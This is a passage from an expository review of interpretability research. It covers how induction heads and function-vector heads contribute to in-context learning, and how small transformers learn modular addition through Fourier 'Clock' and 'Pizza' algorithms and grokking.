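In ordinary prose, much of the benefit of context presumably comes from recurring names, phrases and topics, which induction heads are well suited to predict. Ordinary prose rarely resembles a few-shot prompt, where a series of solved problems is followed by a new one. A mechanism could therefore account for most of the token-loss difference but hardly matter in a few-shot prompt.

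### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova directly tested how induction heads affect few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average outputs recorded on ordinary English text. They did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, to check that any drop in accuracy wasn't just due to damaging an important layer.

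The main tasks use patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In the repetition task, each example is a string of four letters, labelled "Foo" if it repeats like Q A Q A and "Bar" if it is random. In the word-pair task, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. If the query is "mango shark", the prompt contains no other pair starting with "mango", so the model can't succeed by matching the exact word. A harder version has four categories and four labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt for the two-label tasks and twenty for the four-label task.

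| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
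| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Without 1% of its heads, or about ten heads, Llama-3-8B does little better on the repetition task than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. The larger model lost less accuracy on most tasks, even though 1% of its heads is about 23. When the task had two labels, it still classified 89% of the word pairs correctly with 3% of its heads removed, so other parts of the network must be able to do most of that task.

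On standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, a model may do quite well without examples. Crosbie and Shutova therefore measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none, and how far each ablation reduced that improvement. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reduced the improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On film reviews, removing the induction heads reduced it by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate-speech detection was an exception in Llama-3-8B, and on one task in InternLM2-20B, removing a random 3% of heads appeared to do more harm than removing the induction heads, partly because accuracy without examples had gone up.

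Ablating a head removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to induction, so they also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would produce. In the word-pair task, for instance, a fruit token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed earlier fruits, and a colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B, this did about as much harm as ablation when applied to 1% of the heads, and somewhat less at 3%. In InternLM2-20B, it did more harm than ablation. On the repetition task, blocking this attention in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the same heads were ablated.

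Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. That seems right, but the result for the larger model probably also has a simpler cause. A head that can't attend to the right tokens has to spread its attention over the wrong ones and so adds misleading information to the residual stream, whereas an ablated head only adds a constant.

They also say that their experiments don't rule out other mechanisms that matter as much as induction heads or more, because removing one part of a model doesn't test the others.

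### Function-vector heads

Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold", "tall: short" and eight other pairs of opposites, and then "early:". The model has to work out that the task is to give opposites, and then find the opposite of "early". It can't copy the answer, because "late" isn't in the prompt. Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, had found that models form a compact vector that represents such a task. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. Function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs carry the vector.

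Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in the seven Pythia models they studied, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. To score a head, they first average its output over many correct prompts for one task. Then they take a prompt in which the answers are shuffled, so that "hot" might go with "short", and put the average in place of the head's normal output. The score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer:

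score = P(correct answer, shuffled prompt with the head's average output) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

If the model gives "late" a probability of 3% after the shuffled prompt and 11% after the replacement, the head scores 0.08 on that prompt (these numbers are invented). The head's final score is its average over prompts and tasks.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15%. But the two scores are related. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, and in most models a typical induction head had a higher function-vector score than 90 to 95% of the heads.

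This relationship is a problem for any ablation that ranks heads on only one score. Yin and Steinhardt began with such ablations, removing between 1 and 20% of the heads. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. They then repeated the experiment but kept any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they removed function-vector heads but kept the top 2% of induction heads, accuracy still fell a lot.

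In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, the largest of these ablations removed about 200 heads with high induction scores but kept about 20 function-vector heads. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of ablation grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

The order was reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads, which fits poorly with the strong causal evidence that Olsson and colleagues report for small models. Differences in architecture and choice of heads may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

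The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on the answers to few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text, so one would expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot tasks. Using 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to measure the damage reduced this problem, because the heads can't just be specific to the selection tasks. The remaining advantage makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the spared induction heads were no more important than random ones.

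Yin and Steinhardt would explain the large damage from removing ten heads in Llama-3-8B by saying that some of those heads also carry function vectors. That is possible, but neither team measured it in that model. Overlap can't be the explanation in a model where the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score have none in common, because skipping function-vector heads there doesn't change which heads make up the top 1% for induction. The difference between the tasks seems at least as important. When the answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", it is already in the prompt, and a head can solve the task by finding the most similar earlier example and copying its label, whereas for opposites the model has to produce a new word.

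The experiment with blocked attention is also inconclusive. A function-vector head presumably has to attend to the labels or answers in the examples to identify the task. If some of the blocked heads were function-vector heads, blocking their attention to the labels would stop them from identifying the task as well.

### Former induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores began a sustained rise at around step 16,000 that lasted until the end of training. Many of the heads that finished with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

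Their preferred explanation is that heads learn induction first, and that learning to find and copy relevant material may bring a head partway to summarising what the examples have in common. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when the induction heads appear and keeps rising long after their scores have levelled off, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the earlier caution that induction heads could do most of the in-context learning when they form but no longer do so by the end of training.

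They also consider whether these heads might carry out both induction and something else, with the induction score falling only because their attention becomes more varied. If the combination were essential, removing heads with a high function-vector score and a low induction score should have little effect, but it did serious damage. The stepping-stone idea doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to stop induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

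### Copying tokens and copying words

The looser kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues described needs heads that copy meanings as well as tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found such heads in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They call these concept induction heads and refer to the ordinary kind as token induction heads.

A long word often consists of several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, might be "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues build a prompt from a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens followed by "w". They save each head's output at the last random token before the second "w". They then insert the saved output at the same place in another prompt, whose first half has different random tokens and no "waxwing". If this raises the probability of "ax" after "w", the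 head must have carried more than the next token, because "w" is already in the prompt and copying it alone would have no such effect.

They averaged this effect over 1,024 names and phrases of varying length. The heads with the largest effects had little overlap with those that were best at copying the next random token. Some heads also raised the probability of random tokens two places ahead, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for meaningful phrases. This suggests that the heads copy meaningful units and not just longer stretches of text. Before "windowpane", a token head attends to the first token of the earlier "windowpane", while a concept head attends to its last token, where the model has been able to combine the parts into one word. A few heads do some of both.

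Feucht and colleagues then removed one kind of head at a time while the model worked through lists of ten words:

- Without the top concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens.
- Without the top token heads, it could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate.
- Copying English words survived either ablation, presumably because each kind of head could do it alone.

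Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are harder to tell apart.

The name "dual-route" comes from research on reading, in which psychologists distinguish a route through the letters from a route through whole words. Some patients with brain injuries have lost the letter route, and one of them read "canary" as "parrot". Llama-2-7B made a similar error after Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and prompted it to repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. It kept the meaning but changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out a phrase. Llama-3-8B, prompted to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it more compactly.

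The same study helps explain how concept heads and function-vector heads contribute to translation. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead transferred the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. So the concept heads carried the word's meaning and the function-vector heads carried the output language. The two roles are not completely separate, because in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

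This partly supports the looser hypothesis of 2022. Large models do have heads that find relevant material earlier in the prompt and carry its meaning forward, much as Olsson and colleagues predicted. But they expected the same heads to copy random tokens as well, and the strongest heads of each kind are mostly different. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads were good at copying tokens earlier in training, so the two kinds of head may share an origin. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

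### Recalling lists and producing speech

If induction heads mainly copy things in order, removing them should do the most harm on tasks that test only order. Bajaj and colleagues tested this with lists of 14 letters. The prompt showed examples of lists being repeated, and the model then had to repeat a new one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally gave the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 heads with high induction scores lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing 50 induction heads eliminated correct recall, and removing 50 random heads had no effect.

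The contrast did not appear at every number of heads removed. Removing 25 random heads from the version of Llama without instruction tuning did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads (leaving scores of 0.46 and 0.54), and removing 100 random heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced its score to zero, compared with 0.25 for induction heads. The ranking of heads in the list experiment may also be less informative than usual. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reached 0.3. The two teams used random sequences of different lengths, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

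Another of their experiments shows that having the heads doesn't guarantee the behaviour. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave that word less than 0.1%, below the 0.2% it would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the list. The same model recalled lists of letters almost perfectly when the prompt contained examples. One repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is repeating, so a good predictor shouldn't always predict the word its induction heads promote.

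Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to speech in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*. They studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on a mixture of text and speech. It represents speech as tokens that each stand for 25 milliseconds. The model had to read a written sentence aloud after seeing examples of other sentences with their recordings. A single example clearly improved its performance.

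Pouw and colleagues ranked the heads by prefix matching on speech tokens and, separately, on text tokens. The two lists of 50 heads had 25 in common. Zeroing the outputs of the heads on either list greatly reduced performance, while zeroing 50 random heads made only a small difference. Zeroing just the 25 heads unique to the speech list did about as much harm as zeroing all 50. They describe the loss of in-context learning as complete in their summary but as substantial in their results. "Substantial" is the safer description, given the known problems with zero ablation. They also didn't separate out function-vector heads, so the same doubt applies to this experiment as to the ablations in text.

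Other abilities don't depend on induction. Saldaña Ulloa measured an effect of the written form of words on a model's predictions and found that 100.9% of the effect remained after the induction circuit was removed.

### How far the evidence reaches

The largest model in these direct ablations is InternLM2-20B. According to Crosbie and Shutova, Hritik Bansal and colleagues studied a larger model, OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters, and found that they could remove up to 70% of its attention heads with little loss across a variety of tasks. The heads that mattered for few-shot learning overlapped to some degree with those that had high prefix-matching scores, but they did not test removing the induction heads as a group. Bajaj and colleagues say their results might differ in larger models, and none of these experiments includes a frontier model.

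Within that range, the copying mechanism is well supported. Several teams found induction heads in different model families, and removing them usually damages verbatim copying and tasks whose answer is a label already in the prompt. The claim that they account for most in-context learning is not supported for few-shot learning in general, at least in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, where function-vector heads matter more. Induction heads may still account for most of the token-loss difference. Removing them affects it more than removing function-vector heads does, but that comparison doesn't show whether induction heads supply more than half of the total, and the shrinking gap in larger models is a reason to doubt that they do.

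## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Unlike an induction head, which nobody can check on every possible text, a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run it on all of them and record every activation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with a small transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that it adds numbers by adding angles.

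Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Each input has three tokens, the numbers *a* and *b* and then "=", and the network gives its answer at the last position. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. At the start of training, the network has no information about the order of the numbers, so the token for 50 is no closer to the token for 51 than to the token for 7.

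Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update and so discourages solutions that need large weights. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others for thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. A sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

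### Adding angles

The network arranges the numbers around a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, and the network stores this position as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Because 113 steps of size *w* make exactly *k* full turns, *a* and *a* + 113 land on the same point, and the network needs no extra step to take the remainder.

The attention heads and the MLP combine the two positions into the position of the sum:

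cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

(The published paper has a typing error in the first of these, with cos(*wa*) where cos(*wb*) should be.) The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For each candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this last step needs only a weighted sum. The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower for every other candidate.

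If *k* is 14, the number *a* sits at mark 14*a* on a dial with 113 marks, counting around the dial as many times as needed. This puts 50 at mark 22 and 80 at mark 103. Adding the two positions gives 125, which is mark 12 on the second time around. The number at mark 12 is 17, which is 50 + 80 modulo 113. The cosine and sine are (0.34, 0.94) for 50 and (0.85, −0.53) for 80. The identity gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79, which is the cosine at mark 12.

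Nanda and colleagues call this method the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Later researchers usually call it the Clock.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

On the dial for *k* = 14, the number 25 is at mark 11, next to the correct answer, 17. Although 25 is 8 away from 17, its score is cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, about 0.0015 less than the maximum. Every other value of *k* has the same problem with some other wrong answer, because 113 is prime and so the numbers fill all 113 marks.

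The network gets around this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found five in their main network, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and named them the key frequencies. With equal weights, the scores are:

| *k* | Right answer | Answer 8 away | Answer 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
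| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The answer 8 away now scores about 3.6 less than the right one, mainly because *k* = 35 puts them almost on opposite sides of the circle. The highest-scoring wrong answers are the two 16 away, and they still score 2.4 less.

Using several frequencies lets the network keep its weights much smaller. For the right answer to be 1,000 times as likely as the next most likely answer, their logits must differ by about 6.9. A network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 4,500 to produce that difference, whereas one with these five could multiply the sum of its cosines by 3. Weight decay discourages very large multipliers.

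### Evidence from weights and activations

A Fourier transform splits any table of 113 values into a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of each number, and found only six frequencies with noticeable strength. Later parts of the network used five of them. Attention weights, neuron activations and logits were also periodic. Such regularity is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't identify the network's calculation, because many different calculations could use waves.

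The output weights are more informative. Multiplying the last two matrices gives a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the network scores candidates as described, this map should contain only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in *c* for each key frequency. A rank-10 matrix made of those patterns matched the real one with an error below 0.55% of its size.

Each pattern has a matching direction in the neuron activations, and the activation along that direction determines how strongly the network applies the pattern. Under the algorithm, activations along these ten directions should follow cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and these waves explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. In the direction for the cosine at *k* = 14, for example, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) and −43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), close to the equal and opposite coefficients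 in the identity.

The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for each candidate answer on each input. A sum of five terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), each with one adjustable weight, explains 95% of their variance.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines, cosines and their products at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Nanda and colleagues grouped these neurons by frequency and found that each group affected the logits only through the sine and cosine at its own frequency.

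### Evidence from ablations

The evidence so far is correlational. To check whether the network depends on these waves, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
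| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

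Deleting most of the network's activity improves it, presumably because the deleted part is mostly noise that slightly disturbs answers the circuit already gets right. The improvements are tiny, since a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means a probability of 99.99998% for the correct answer. The last row shows a much larger effect. Without ten of the 512 directions, the network does worse than guessing, so those ten directions are both sufficient and necessary for the task.

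Nanda and colleagues ignored one path, through which the residual stream bypasses the MLP and feeds directly into the logits. Blocking this path increased the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ and left the accuracy unchanged, so ignoring it seems reasonable.

They trained four more networks from different random starts. Each had three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones, and removing them increased the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Networks with two layers, or with moduli of 53 and 109, gave broadly similar results. The fit was worse in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, where the predicted cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits.

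### How the network multiplies

The identities require products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), and a ReLU neuron can't multiply its inputs. Attention heads can, because they multiply attention weights by values. At "=", each head divides almost all its attention between the two numbers. If it gives *a* a weight of 0.5 + *g* and *b* a weight of 0.5 − *g*, and copies the values *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*), its output is

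0.5 (*V*(*a*) + *V*(*b*)) + *g* (*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*))

Nanda and colleagues found that *g* is roughly proportional to the difference between a wave in *a* and the same wave in *b*, such as cos(*wa*) − cos(*wb*). If *g* has this form and the values contain the same cosines, the last term contains the product cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*).

Two of the four heads work like this, at *k* = 35 and *k* = 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical values, so their products cancel and together they only strengthen the original waves. The MLP therefore must compute the products for the remaining three frequencies.

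Nanda and colleagues showed that formulas with products describe the neurons' outputs well, but they did not explain how a layer of ReLUs creates those products, which is the biggest gap in the original explanation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that this left the MLP as a black box, which one could describe only by running it on every input. The good fit to the logits doesn't show how a network adds either, because the same cosine formula explained 98% of the variance when Yip and colleagues fitted it to networks that add by a different method, known as the Pizza.

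He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out an answer for a simpler network, which has one layer of 512 ReLU neurons, no attention, and a modulus of 23. Each neuron has one frequency and a phase φ, a starting angle that differs between neurons. Its input is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ). If the neuron squared this sum, the result would include

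2 cos(*wa* + φ) cos(*wb* + φ) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* − *b*))

The first term on the right is the wave that the network needs, shifted by 2φ. He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights follow cos(*wc* + 2φ), with exactly twice the input phase. Multiplying the two waves gives

½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)

The first half is the correct score and is the same for every neuron at that frequency. The second half depends on the neuron's phase φ, so it cancels when the network adds up many neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, leaving the correct score.

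The square also contains cos²(*wa* + φ) and cos²(*wb* + φ), which do not cancel and raise the scores of 2*a* and 2*b*. He and colleagues prove that, with all frequencies present and evenly spread phases, these false peaks are half as high as the true one when *a* and *b* differ. The correct answer therefore still scores highest, and larger weights increase the probability the network assigns to it.

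A ReLU equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 part cancels across the evenly spread phases, leaving |*x*|/2, which, like a square, has the same value for *x* and −*x*. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in a trained network without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |*x*|, *x*² or *x*⁴, but accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing, with *x* or *x*³, which have no such symmetric part.

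Yip and colleagues had found the same doubled phases in transformers that add modulo 59. They treat the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral over φ, in which each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. In their main network, the actual error was 3 to 5%, but the upper bound they could prove from the weights, without running the network on every input, was between 48 and 70%. So the description is accurate, but it doesn't yet explain why the errors of individual neurons cancel so well. They trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151 the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron.

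*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that in a ReLU network, the phases for *a* and *b* can be separate and random, as long as each neuron's output phase is their sum. The chance of a correct answer then approaches 100% as the number of neurons grows. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a network by hand in which small groups of ReLUs approximate squares with short straight lines. This design needs 36 neurons for each unit of the modulus, or 4,068 for modulus 113. The trained transformer has only 512, so it must use a method that needs fewer neurons.

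Evenly spread phases are probably a large part of what happens in Nanda and colleagues' original transformer too, but nobody has shown this. The network studied by He and colleagues has no attention, and Yip and colleagues fixed all attention weights at one half. In the original transformer, by contrast, two attention heads already supply some of the products.

### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

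Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, also on arithmetic tasks. Test accuracy stays low long after the network has memorised its training pairs, then rises suddenly. Nanda and colleagues already knew the final circuit, so they could use two measures to look for progress that test accuracy did not show.

Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies in the logits. It falls when the circuit begins to work, even if the rest of the network still makes the answers wrong. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those waves. Memorised answers should survive this removal because they are spread over many frequencies. If excluded loss rises, the network has begun to depend on the circuit even for pairs it had memorised.

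| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network gradually replaced one way of answering the training pairs with another, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test accuracy was slow to improve because the memorised material still added errors on unseen pairs, and it rose when the network lost that material during cleanup.

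Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay drives both later phases. The weights needed for memorisation grow with the number of training pairs, while those needed for the circuit do not. Weight decay should therefore favour the circuit once there is enough data. The sum of the squared weights did fall during circuit formation, and fell faster during cleanup.

The amount of training data affected whether and when the network generalised. With 10 or 20% of the pairs, it never generalised within 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised immediately. With a modulus of 401, where 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, the network also generalised immediately. With a modulus of 53, where 30% is only about 840 examples, it generalised only after Nanda and colleagues made weight decay five times as strong.

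Both measures can be calculated only in hindsight, because they require knowing the final key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when grokking will happen.

### What later work confirms and revises

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) confirms that features can improve well before test accuracy does, with two measures that don't require knowing which frequencies the network will eventually use. The first is the share of the variation in a layer's activations that depends only on *a* + *b*. The second tests whether the activations already contain enough information to answer unseen pairs, by fitting a new output layer to the training pairs at each stage.

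They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 31, and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During those updates, each network's training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The new output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The share that depends on *a* + *b* rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, where even an ideal network with squaring neurons would reach only 0.4. In one-layer transformers with moduli of 89 and 113, the training loss rose while accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%.

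Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual training method that moves the weights by a fixed distance at each update, however small the gradient is. Features may therefore change more during a plateau than in ordinary training.

He and colleagues describe the memorisation phase differently from Nanda and colleagues, who describe the key frequencies as unused at that stage. In He and colleagues' network, all the frequencies in each neuron were already growing during memorisation, at different speeds, so the network had a noisy version of the Fourier solution from early on. It first memorised pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and for a while got the others wrong. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the strongest kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. Finally, weight decay came to dominate and slowly brought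 test accuracy close to 100%. The weights were still growing overall when the test loss began to drop, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network they were shrinking. The two networks differ in architecture, modulus and the share of the data used for training, so both descriptions may be right.

The same study explains how a neuron ends up with a single frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The one that starts strongest, with its output phase closest to twice its input phase, grows fastest and comes to dominate. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a related case in which some frequencies are stronger than others in the input itself, and the network learns the strongest first. Ordinary number tokens favour no frequency, so it makes sense that the result depends on the random starting weights and that Nanda and colleagues found different key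 frequencies in each run. This doesn't explain why their main network kept only five of 56 frequencies, since He and colleagues' network used all 11 available to it.

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting), but *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Most of each update goes into this scaling. Eventually the correct logit is so far above the others that their exponentials are lost to rounding when the exponentials are summed in ordinary 32-bit precision. At a gap of about 17, the calculated loss is exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer produces any gradient.

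Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a similar function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive logits. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 had been stuck at chance on unseen pairs, but with this change they grokked without regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially. When Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, the networks generalised without the usual delay.

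So grokking does not require weight decay or shrinking weights. Weight decay may still have driven the cleanup in Nanda and colleagues' runs, and it may have helped partly by keeping the logits small enough to avoid rounding errors. But the argument that networks end up using the circuit because it needs smaller weights can't fully explain why they generalise.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that weight decay only makes the embeddings of the numbers more uniform, and that this is not enough for grokking. In their analysis, a network answers an unseen pair correctly only if a training pair with the same answer is close enough, so the choice of training pairs limits how high test accuracy can go. They consider Fourier measures needlessly complicated and propose instead to track the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, which they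 report changes almost exactly in step with test loss.

This distance is easier to calculate and doesn't require understanding the circuit first. But it reveals little about how the network adds, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of frequency. Consecutive numbers are 0.76 radii apart on the circle for *k* = 14 and 1.98 radii apart, almost the maximum, on the circle for *k* = 52. Both circles work equally well for addition, because multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo 113 leaves the structure of the task unchanged. A fall in the distance during one training run may reflect smaller embeddings as much as better organised ones, and a difference between two runs could simply mean that they settled on different frequencies.

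## Modular addition in other networks: one algorithm or several

The networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed all had ordinary attention, which can multiply a wave in one number by a wave in the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing all the attention weights at equal values, so attention could only add the two numbers' vectors. The altered network still learned to add modulo 59, but it used an algorithm they called the Pizza instead of the Clock.

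### Adding by way of a midpoint

Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and uses its direction.

On a clock face, where the modulus is 12, the numbers 1 and 3 sit at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint is at 60°, in the direction of the 2. The midpoint of 0 and 4 is in the same direction but closer to the centre. The pair 6 and 10 has the same sum modulo 12, and its midpoint is in the direction of the 8, opposite the 2. Every pair that adds to 4 modulo 12 has its midpoint on this line through the centre. Pairs with other sums have their midpoints on other lines, so a network can compute the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on.

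The midpoint of *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

Its direction is half the angle of the answer, or the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because 60° and 240° both double to 120°, which is where the 4 is. Zhong and colleagues work through a version that doubles the angle using absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) = |*x*|.

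1. Average the two points to get the midpoint, (*x*, *y*).
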